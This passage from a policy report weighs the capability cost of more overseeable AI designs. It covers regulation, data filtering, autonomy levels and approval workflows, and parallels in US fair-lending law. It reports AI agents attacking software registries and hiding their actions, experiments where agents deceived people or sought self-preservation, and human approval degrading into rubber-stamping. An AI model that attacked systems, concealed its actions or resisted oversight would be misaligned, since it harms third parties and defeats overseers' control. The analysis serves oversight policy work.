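Such uncertainty may already have affected what companies report under another duty. The Act requires them to report serious incidents, but its definition of an incident was written for finished AI systems and fits cyberattacks by a model poorly. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not its agents' May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. LawAI thinks the unclear scope of the duty may be part of the reason. "Alternative design" is vaguer than "serious incident", so a duty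 that relied on it would need a careful definition.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report certain incidents and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. LawAI notes that the law sets no minimum standard for the frameworks and no criteria that the summaries must address. None of these duties requires developers to report how much capability a more overseeable design would lose. The office couldn't readily demand that figure either, because SB 53 does not authorise it to require a technical investigation or even a follow-up report after an incident.

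LawAI points out that under the wording "any assessment", a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal use less thoroughly. A duty to disclose any existing comparison between architectures would similarly give a developer a reason never to make one, or to stop before the results became embarrassing, so a rule on alternative designs would have to require the comparison itself.

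In the meantime, a company could promise in its own framework to report how much capability a more overseeable design would lose. SB 53 makes framework commitments enforceable until the developer changes the framework, so this promise would carry more weight than the same one in a blog post. LawAI encourages technical staff to press their employers for detailed framework commitments, such as reporting how an internal model differs from the company's best public model, including any added catastrophic risk. That comparison would help regulators, but the public model is usually older and weaker, so the comparison would not show what a more overseeable version of the new model could do.

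California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to the law. LawAI proposes that the state should be able to compel records and testimony after an incident and direct a developer to investigate specified questions. Officials investigating a break-in could then ask whether a more readable design would have exposed the agents' plan sooner and how much capability it would have sacrificed, but these powers would not let them ask before an incident. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect the state's decisions to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

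AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act with the laws of California and Illinois as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these categories includes the performance of a design the developer did not choose, so New York's law also does not require developers to report how much capability a more overseeable design would lose.

### The bills in Congress

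Federal law could change what developers must report more quickly than state law could. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, September 2026) describes a Senate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The measure would help only if the required disclosures included a comparison with the capability of a more overseeable design.

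By early December, members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a structure that all three share, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none would directly require a capability-cost figure, but each would create a regulator that might ask for one:

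- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This gives the regulator the most leverage, because it could refuse to consider an application that lacked the comparison.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see the results of trials between architectures. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give a developer a reason to find out what a more overseeable design would cost.
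- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator could ask about alternative designs as part of an evaluation but would have less basis for insisting.

The MONITOR Act would largely formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House has also given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If their terms of engagement allowed it, these auditors could ask developers how much capability a more overseeable design would lose. If developers were required to report that figure, they might challenge the requirement on constitutional grounds, and regulators would need a way to check the figure.

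In the table below, the columns separate what each proposal or rule covers about the chosen model from what it covers about the alternative.

| Proposal or rule | Monitorability of the chosen model | Monitorability of alternatives | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Yes | No | Only if the developer includes it when documenting its decision |
| Delaney and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
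| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | No | No |
| Davies and Bearman | Yes | Faithfulness before and after post-training | No |
| Redwood Research | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the effect of a change on overall capability |
| EU code of practice | Partly, through legibility | Not required | Not required, but the AI Office could demand it |
| California's SB 53 | Not specifically | Outside | Outside |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not specifically | Outside | Outside |
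| MONITOR Act (bill) | Up to the regulator | Up to the regulator | Regulator could make it a condition of approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Up to the regulator | Up to the regulator | Evaluators inside the company could ask for it |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Up to the regulator | Up to the regulator | Regulator could ask, with less basis for insisting |

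## Narrower scope and less autonomy: what is known of their cost

Most of these proposals and laws concern how well people can read a model's reasoning. A developer can also make a system easier to oversee by limiting what it knows and does, or by making it stop for a person's approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, show that these limits are independent of each other. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools may consult its user before each step.

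### Leaving a subject out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured what a language model loses when its developer removes a dangerous subject from its training data. The researchers chose biology that could help someone make a weapon, and tested the model's knowledge of it with questions on related but harmless topics.

A program searched every training document for terms on a blocklist. The strong filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% of those in a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. A weaker filter used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the second set. The classifier cleared nearly half of them, so this filter removed only 4.96% of the documents in that set.

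Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, some of the remaining text was used twice to reach that total. Filtering increased the computation by less than 1%.

The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tests covering 53 school and professional subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. In the hardest version of the biology test, where a model judges each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They also resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models withstood when developers added safeguards only after training.

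These results imply a computing factor of about 1.01 for tasks outside biology. For the missing topics, there may be no factor large enough, because more training on the same filtered text would not supply the missing facts.

However, the general test left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap so much with the dangerous material. Legitimate users in those fields are the most likely to notice a loss. One question in the test of dangerous knowledge asks which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapy researcher may well need to know. A developer's report on lost capability would have to count a wrong answer as both a safety gain and a loss for that researcher.

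A developer could limit this loss. The filtered models could still answer biology questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. This is a weakness in a model that anyone can download and connect to a search engine, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running the model on its own servers could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. The loss would then fall mainly on people the company had not vetted, though vetting would add delay and expense.

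Filtering training data helps with oversight by giving the developer grounds to argue that the model cannot do a certain kind of harm, which leaves less to watch for. It doesn't make the model's reasoning easier to read, and it seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up general tendencies from almost anywhere, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents. If so, filtering would do little about an agent's tendency to deceive people or exceed its instructions.

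There is also little evidence about the most capable models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model got half of a standard set of biology questions right, and their models were weaker than others of the same size. They tested knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions and did not test the models as agents. They also warn that removing so much text, about one document in twelve, could have effects that standard tests miss. A leading developer would need to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes to see whether the loss in capability stays negligible as models improve.

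### Models built for one job

*Deep Ignorance* compares two general models, one of which lacks knowledge of a particular subject, so it does not show what a company would lose by replacing a general model with one built for a single job. The specialised model may match or beat the general one at that job, in which case the loss would be in other tasks and in unusual cases within the job.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a month, of which 900 are on a standard form. (The figures are invented.) A specialised model reads the standard forms with 97% accuracy and passes the other 100 claims to staff. A general model reads the standard forms with 96% accuracy and can also attempt the rest, though less reliably. On a test of standard forms alone, the specialised model scores one percentage point higher. But if each of the other claims takes 15 minutes to process by hand, staff spend 25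 hours a month on work that the test does not measure.

A fair comparison would require running both models on every claim the insurer receives and tuning each with equal effort. The result would apply to that insurer's claims and would provide little evidence about software or medicine.

Taking tools away from a general model is an easier way to narrow it. Without any new training, the developer can run the same model with and without its browser, for example, and list the tasks that become impossible. This list is more useful to a customer than an average score, because a company that never needs the browser loses nothing by giving it up, even if the average falls a lot.

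### Levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale to help classify by risk the agents that companies build for themselves.

| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
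|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts on the user's commands |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone except in specified risky situations, where it needs permission |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone while the user can only monitor it |

Feng and colleagues illustrate their scale with a user who wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user decides to look for reports, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user finds. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, perhaps assigning the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. The user can also take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3, the agent carries out the whole plan and asks which topics deserve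 more attention. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take control.

The model, tools and request stay the same in the example, so a developer could turn it into an experiment by giving one agent the same tasks at level 3 and level 5 and comparing the results. The more overseeable version is the same model with different instructions and a different interface, so the objection that nobody can measure a system the developer never built doesn't apply. The developer would still have to pay people to act as users, which makes these trials slower and more expensive than automated tests.

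Anyone reporting such results would have to name the scale as well as the level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales whose levels do not match. On one, a level 2 system can do "a range of automated tasks", which describes its scope as much as its independence. On another, a level 2 AI is a consultant that contributes only when a person calls on it. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the lead.

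The report would also have to state whether a person or another AI system gives the approval. Feng and colleagues count an AI system as a possible user, so an agent that needed a second model's approval before every action would have little autonomy on their scale, even if no person saw the requests. Approval by a model is faster and cheaper than approval by a person, but it makes oversight depend on how reliable the second model is.

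### What approvals cost

Benchmark scores are a poor measure of what is lost by giving an agent less autonomy. Feng and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks focus narrowly on how accurately an agent completes tasks by itself. When an agent has to wait for people, much of the loss is delay, human labour and tasks that nobody attempts.

In another invented example, customers ask an agent to do 100 tasks. When it works alone, a person spends five minutes checking each result. In the alternative design, the agent must ask for approval four times per task. Each approval takes a person five minutes, and each request adds half an hour to the task. Fifteen tasks lapse because nobody is available to approve them before the deadline.

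| Measure | Agent works alone | Four approvals per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 100 | 85 |
| Correct results | 80 | 78 |
| Correct results as a share of attempts | 80% | 92% |
| Time per task | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Human time per task | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total human time | 500 minutes | 1,700 minutes |

With approvals, customers would get two fewer correct results, wait three times as long and do more than three times as much work. Yet a benchmark that scored only the attempted tasks would show that approvals had improved the agent by 12 percentage points. The developer also could not express the customers' loss as a computing factor, because faster computers would not make people answer sooner.

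The approvals also reduce the number of wrong results from 20 to 7. If an hour of human time costs $60, the extra 1,200 minutes cost $1,200, or about $92 for each mistake prevented. Leaving aside the delay and the two lost results, the approvals are worthwhile if a mistake costs more than that. A mistake in a draft memo usually costs less, while a payment to the wrong account could cost far more. A developer could therefore reasonably require approvals in one product and omit them in another, and reporting a single figure for both would mislead customers of each.

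The extra human time can also have benefits. Feng and colleagues note that people who stay involved in a task can learn from it, as language students do when they write their own translations. They recommend level 1 for work that demands expertise and where errors have serious consequences. A hospital, for example, might want its junior doctors to spend the extra 15 minutes so that they learn.

To replace these invented figures with real ones, developers would have to record waiting time, human labour and abandoned tasks as well as accuracy. Feng and colleagues suggest tests in which a user works with the agent. Running such tests with and without approvals would provide these figures, provided the users were as busy and easily distracted as real customers.

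### The case for less autonomous systems

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people rise as users give up more control. They define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They think systems that keep some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit, though the balance depends on how much independence the system has, how complex its tasks are and what the people involved do.

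Even if risk rises with autonomy, the benefits could rise faster. Figures on how much capability is lost by limiting autonomy would help show whether they do. If requiring approvals tripled the time a task took but prevented only harmless mistakes, the more independent agent might offer a better balance of benefit and risk. The argument for limiting autonomy is strongest where a single error could do severe or irreversible damage, because saving a few hours on each task would not make up for it.

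An agent's actual autonomy may also differ from what its developer intended. *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. A scale based on intended autonomy would not have recorded that behaviour. A developer that claims its agent stops for approval should therefore also report how often the agent goes ahead without it.

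*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, goes further and proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and answer questions but not pursue goals in the world. Bengio and his co-authors cite experiments in which AI agents deceived people or tried to preserve themselves. They argue from the precautionary principle, which holds that society should avoid a potentially catastrophic risk even before anyone has proved how large it is.

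"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" suggests that Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic system, could help human researchers make discoveries, including in AI safety. A chemist could ask it which of several compounds was most likely to work, but a person would still have to order the materials, run the experiment and report the results. The main disadvantage compared with an agent would therefore be the extra human labour, especially in work with many small steps, such as software development.

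Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail on agents that other developers build. The agent would keep most of its usefulness, and the loss would come from running the guardrail and from harmless actions that it blocked. If an agent took 2,000 actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocked 1% of them, people would need to sort out 20 false alarms daily. These losses will remain hard to estimate until someone builds the system and tests it alongside ordinary agents. So far, the case for Scientist AI rests more on how bad the risks of agents could be than on evidence of its usefulness.

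### When approval becomes a formality

Requiring approval achieves little if people approve requests without checking them. A person who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row has little reason to study the next one. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approvals from becoming meaningless, and *Defining AI Agents* warns of over-reliance even at the first level of one scale.

The pressure to approve quickly grows with the number of agents. If 700 agents each asked for permission every ten minutes, they would send 4,200 requests an hour. Giving each request 30 seconds would require 35 people working without a break. At five seconds per request, six people would be enough, but they could do little more than read each request and click. If a developer reported only the labour cost, the hurried system would look better than the careful one.

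A developer can check whether approvals work by planting harmful requests among the ordinary ones and counting how many the approvers reject. Suppose they reject 18 out of 20 when they have 30 seconds per request, and 6 out of 20 when they have five seconds. The five-second review then needs about a sixth of the labour but catches only a third as many harmful requests. A customer needs both figures to decide whether the longer review is worth the extra staff.

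Asking for approval only before risky actions, as at level 4, saves labour and may keep people more alert. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are risky. Sending an email is usually harmless, unless it contains a false tip to the police. The planted requests should therefore include harmful actions that look routine, and the developer should report how many of these were never sent to a person for approval.

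### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft accepted some of these losses in principle when it published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Gibson (2026) explains in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the draft puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence and unchecked autonomy. Models must stay within the bounds their operators set and may not expand their own goals. Any agents they delegate work to must operate under limits at least as strict.

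*Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft also bars models from hiding their reasoning. Reuters adds that models must never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. A model that broke the rules to finish its task would therefore have failed, so Microsoft is prepared to let some tasks go unfinished.

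The draft limits scope as well as autonomy. It forbids models to write exploit code. Criminals use such code, but security teams also use it to test their own systems, and those teams would need another tool or more time. A model that obeyed the rule would do very badly on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, but its score would be a result of Microsoft's decision and almost no evidence of the model's ability.

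Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on the draft code and plans to use the final version to guide model development from 2027. It could then measure the loss in capability by giving the same tasks to versions of a model trained with and without the code. Some of the tasks that the version trained with the code left unfinished would be ones the code was meant to prevent, such as helping with a cyberattack. Others would be harmless tasks it abandoned because it was too cautious, and Microsoft could try to get the model to complete those without weakening human control.

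## Less discriminatory alternatives in US lending

US lenders have had to make a comparison much like the one proposed for AI developers. When a credit model turns down more applicants from one group than from another, a court or regulator can ask whether a different model would have served the lender as well while doing less harm. The answer depends on how much accuracy the lender would lose by switching.

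### The three-step test

Disparate-impact law covers practices that look neutral but fall more heavily on a protected group, such as Black applicants, women or older people. Nobody has to prove that the lender meant to discriminate. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, describe how the burden moves between the two sides in court:

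1. The plaintiff shows that the practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need with less harm.

In an invented example, a bank approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. When sued, it defends its credit score by showing that people with low scores default more often. The plaintiff then produces a different score that predicts default just as well and would approve 54% of Black applicants. If the court agrees that this score would meet the bank's needs, the bank is liable for using the original one.

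The Supreme Court established the test in 1971, in a case about a power company that required high-school diplomas for jobs that did not need them. Regulators and lower courts extended it to lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. By 1997 the regulator of national banks was applying it to credit-scoring models. Under its guidance, a lender might break the law by using a factor if it could use a less harmful one that was comparably predictive. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the test also applies under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

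Courts have seldom reached the third step, and regulators' cases usually settle before then. A plaintiff also needs the lender's model and data to build a convincing alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, would therefore require firms to search for alternatives themselves. They rely on the same fact as Rudin's Rashomon set, that many models can predict about equally well, and add that these models can affect groups differently. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that a lender can hardly call its model necessary if a reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate and less harmful one.

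Bank examiners have done more than plaintiffs to make lenders search for less discriminatory alternatives. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders test their models. Examiners can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint, and a lawyer at one lender said the company documented its searches mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination.

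### The search for an alternative to Upstart's model

The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to assess and price personal loans for banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that lenders' use of education data raised charges for people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. That December it signed an agreement, published by the civil rights organisation NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), that appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor.

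Upstart had already reported its model's outcomes beside those of a hypothetical traditional model. It did so under a "no-action letter" from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, which gave it temporary assurance against enforcement action. The Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments* (2019) describes the arrangement. A new model can easily look fair beside a traditional one. The monitor set a harder test by comparing Upstart's model with other versions of itself.

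Lenders generally do not know the race of people who apply for personal loans. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the second of four reports under that title, explains how the monitor used estimates based on surnames and location. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. The monitor then calculated

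adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group.

The invented bank's original score has a ratio of 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, and the plaintiff's alternative has a ratio of 0.90. The monitor looked for alternatives whenever the ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. At Upstart, only the ratio for Black applicants fell below that threshold, in early 2021 and again a year later.

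The threshold also helped the monitor choose between models that affect groups differently. In the monitor's hypothetical, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The monitor would have accepted this model because the ratio for women would remain far above the 0.90 threshold, although a rule against making any group worse off would exclude it.

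The monitor's consultants generated alternatives by building a copy of Upstart's core model and training many versions of it, each with a different combination of input variables. They retuned the settings for each combination, so they did not neglect the alternatives in the way Rudin criticized. They planned to retrain promising versions inside Upstart's system to confirm the results.

### What the alternatives would have cost

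Upstart measured accuracy with a confidential error score that covers both the risk of default and the risk of early repayment, which reduces the interest a lender earns. As in the COMPAS comparison, Upstart tested the model on each part of the data, or fold, in turn and averaged the results.

In its third report (2022), the monitor used five folds and found that the model's average error had a standard error of 10 points. On similar data, the average error would therefore have about a 68% chance of being within 10 points of the reported figure and a 95% chance of being within 20. The monitor considered an alternative good enough if its average error was no more than 10 points higher than that of Upstart's model. It reasoned that Upstart had been willing to use a model whose performance might vary that much, so Upstart could not reasonably call another model in the same range inadequate.

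Most of the alternatives were too inaccurate or did too little for Black applicants. The monitor focused on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

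Model 4 would have raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but its error was outside the 10-point range. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced its model before the monitor finished. The monitor instead recommended the method for future models.

The profit figures probably make the alternatives look worse than they were. They were calculated as if Upstart's model predicted every borrower's behaviour correctly, so any disagreement with it counted as an error by the alternative. The monitor knew this assumption was false and found signs that Upstart's model overestimated defaults. The figures also combine the interests of Upstart and its partners. Upstart earns a fee on each loan and would have gained directly from either alternative, while its partners would have borne the lower profits.

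The public version of the report leaves out the approval ratios of both alternatives as commercially sensitive. Readers can see that Model 2 would have added 4.8 points of error but not how many more Black applicants would have received loans, so they cannot judge whether the fairer model was worth the added error.

The monitor also tested whether a small loss of accuracy would last. It trained a version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans from before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better in two of the five parts of that data. This suggests that some of the original model's advantage came from patterns that soon faded. The evidence is weak, though, because the monitor had chosen the alternative's variables using data up to 2021,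 which included the test loans. The monitor also had to use a simpler model than Upstart's full one.

### How much accuracy is too much to lose

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but it rejected the 10-point range. It preferred to compare two models fold by fold and test whether the difference between them was real. The two methods can lead to different conclusions from the same results.

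| Fold | Error of original model | Error of alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 485 | 5 |
| 2 | 490 | 494 | 4 |
| 3 | 500 | 506 | 6 |
| 4 | 510 | 514 | 4 |
| 5 | 520 | 526 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The original model's error varies enough between folds that its average has a standard error of about 7 points. The alternative passes under the monitor's method because its average error of 505 is within 7 points of the original's 500. It fails under Upstart's method because it is worse on every fold by a similar amount, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

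Upstart's method is the better way to test whether the alternative is less accurate. Some folds are harder than others for both models, and comparing the models on the same fold removes that variation. But with enough data, the method will detect a difference too small for any investor to notice. The monitor wanted to allow for such differences, but its range narrows as the lender runs more tests, and a lender's tolerance for lost accuracy should not depend on how much testing it does. With fifteen folds, the range would have roughly halved, to about 5 points, and Model 2 would barely have passed. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow, because the extra folds reuse the same data.

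Neither calculation shows how large a loss would matter to the business, but Upstart's own practice gives some indication. It usually switched to a new model only if the model reduced the error by at least one point, so it apparently regarded smaller differences as unimportant. One point would therefore be a natural minimum for the loss of accuracy to tolerate in a fairer model.

Upstart argued that it had less room than a bank to give up accuracy, because its business depends on predicting as accurately as possible and its investors are sensitive to errors. In its final report (2024), the monitor replied that a company that accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model. The company has already optimised its existing model for its chosen accuracy measure, so most alternatives will score at least slightly worse, and even an elaborate search for them could become "window-dressing".

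Upstart said its own method could reduce disparities substantially. The method, described in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, trains a second model to detect disparities in the first and uses the results to correct the first. Citing the method's operating costs, Upstart planned to use it for disparate impact only when the ratio was below 0.80, and to use older search methods between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor did not check how well Upstart's method worked.

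The law could not settle the dispute. The test in the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is whether an alternative would meet the business need "as well". Some courts have asked whether it would be "equally effective", and at least one has held that this does not mean identical. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US housing department changed its position between 2020, when it stressed that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and 2023, when it said that some added cost would not rule out an alternative. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement.

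Other lenders also argue privately about how much performance to give up for a fairer model. Some of those described to Black, Bogen and colleagues searched thousands of models for the fairest one within 1–2% of the best performance, while others accepted no loss. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative scoring 0.49 because the original scored 0.50. Another called the issue "the source of half of my misery in life". Some lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it but would not accept a similar decline to reduce discrimination. Executives usually make the final decision, and several interviewees wanted regulators to give them a number for the acceptable loss.

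A duty to report capability cost could lead AI developers into the same dispute. Suppose a developer reports that a more readable model would score two points lower. The developer and its critics can accept that figure and still disagree about whether the loss is unacceptable or trivial. If a regulator wants the report to affect which design the developer chooses, it has to say in advance how large a loss it expects the developer to accept for a given improvement in monitorability. British safety law at least has a general standard for this, which a later section describes.

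### What a search can prove

Even with an agreed tolerance, it would still be hard to know whether a lender had searched properly. Gillis and colleagues offer the most conclusive answer, a method that either finds the least discriminatory linear model or proves that no acceptable one exists. A linear model adds up weighted facts about an applicant, much like a traditional credit score.

They also define a business need more carefully than by overall accuracy. Suppose a lender makes loans of $1,000 and expects $100 in interest on each. One model wrongly rejects ten people who would have repaid and approves five who default, which costs the lender $6,000. Another makes the same number of mistakes but wrongly rejects five and approves ten defaulters, which costs $10,500. Gillis and colleagues therefore accept an alternative f′ to the original model f₀ only if it is no worse on either kind of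 mistake:

FNR(f′) ≤ FNR(f₀) and FPR(f′) ≤ FPR(f₀),

where FNR is the share of good borrowers whom the model rejects and FPR is the share of defaulters whom it approves. Like the proof that CORELS supplies, a proof that no such alternative exists covers only one kind of model and the data in the search.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that accuracy and equal approval rates inevitably conflict only in extremely accurate models, though lenders sometimes argue that they always do. If 80 of 100 applicants in one group and 60 of 100 in another would repay, a perfect model would approve exactly those people, and its approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points. The lender could equalise the rates by turning away 20 good borrowers from the first group. It would still approve 120 of the 140 good borrowers, or 86%, and no defaulters.

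If the lender scores a model by the share of good borrowers it approves minus its false positive rate, this rule scores 0.86. Any model with a lower score could in principle be replaced by one with equal approval rates and at least as high a score. The model in the interviewee's example scored 0.50 on a closely related measure, far below 0.86. But a lender cannot simply adopt this rule, because the lender would have to know in advance who will repay.

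Old data can also make an alternative look much better than it is. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme case of a rule that approves every past applicant who is known to have repaid, rejects the other past applicants, and approves everyone who applies from now on. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and approves new applicants from every group at the same rate, but it is useless to the lender because it would approve every future defaulter.

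The same thing happens less obviously when someone tries many models and keeps the best. Suppose 100 models all have a true approval gap of 10 percentage points, and a lender tests each on a separate random sample of 500 people from each group. By luck alone, the best will probably show a gap of only about 2 points, but its gap among new applicants will be about 10. A lender can guard against this by setting some data aside for a final test. A plaintiff in court usually can't, because both sides have already seen all the data. The lender also learns only whether the people it approved repaid, so neither side can use later records to check how accurate an alternative would have been for those it rejected.

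Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to judge an alternative by how well it could reasonably be expected to perform in the future, and to be wary if it is much more complex than the original. A court deciding whether the lender did something wrong should rely on the data the lender had when it built the model. Otherwise a plaintiff could choose, with hindsight, between two models that had looked identical at the time.

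A lender cannot check every possible alternative model. With 30 input variables, there are more than a billion combinations of them, and training one model a minute would take about 2,000 years. Some methods can skip many of these combinations, but Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, even for a lender with complete information about its applicants. With that information, however, a lender could quickly find a rule that is almost as good. If the law requires only a clear improvement, the difficulty of finding the best possible model is a poor reason not to search for a better one.

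Even a simple search can find a less discriminatory model. Laufer and colleagues retrained standard models up to 100 times on random samples of a public dataset about income, then chose the one with the smallest gap between groups. On fresh data, the gap for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) was about one percentage point smaller than average, and performance rose slightly. For logistic regression, the gap shrank by 1.7 points, but performance fell. On a smaller German credit dataset, the search produced no clear improvement. Even in the random forest tests, the chosen model was the least discriminatory of the 100 on fresh data only 37% of the time. A lender that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing it for that.

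Hays and colleagues calculate when a lender can reasonably stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The lender states what it costs to train another model and how much it values a reduction in disparity. If training costs $200 and the lender values a one-point reduction at $10,000, it should continue until another model is expected to reduce the disparity by less than 0.02 points. Their method gives a statistical upper limit on that expected gain, which the lender can show to a court. In their tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models. The limit applies only to the kind of retraining the lender chose.

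Hays and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the same method to show that they had looked hard enough for a strong model to compare with their own. An AI developer could use it to show that it had tried enough settings for a small, more overseeable model, but it could not train a leading model 60 times.

### The federal retreat

The federal government has since removed much of the pressure on lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*), and by June 2026 the CFPB had removed it from Regulation B. Black, Bogen and colleagues note that this changes the agency's position but does not settle what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself prohibits, and that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate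 impact. The executive order also cannot overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on housing.

Some states have moved the other way. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, over allegations that it had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. One disputed input was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which is similar to the education data that drew attention to Upstart. New Jersey issued guidance on algorithmic discrimination in January 2025 and adopted disparate-impact rules that December. Those rules rest on state discrimination law, so the CFPB's 2026 change did not repeal them.

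However, a state attorney general usually acts after something has gone wrong, whereas federal examiners routinely asked lenders to show how they had searched for less discriminatory alternatives. Lenders that have already built testing teams may keep them, especially while private lawsuits remain possible. But the interviews give little reason to expect them to search as hard without examiners. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

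## Least restrictive means in US constitutional law

When an American government restricts speech or religious exercise, it may have to prove that no less restrictive measure would achieve its aim. This least-restrictive-means test puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a borrower who challenges a lender's model usually has to produce the fairer alternative.

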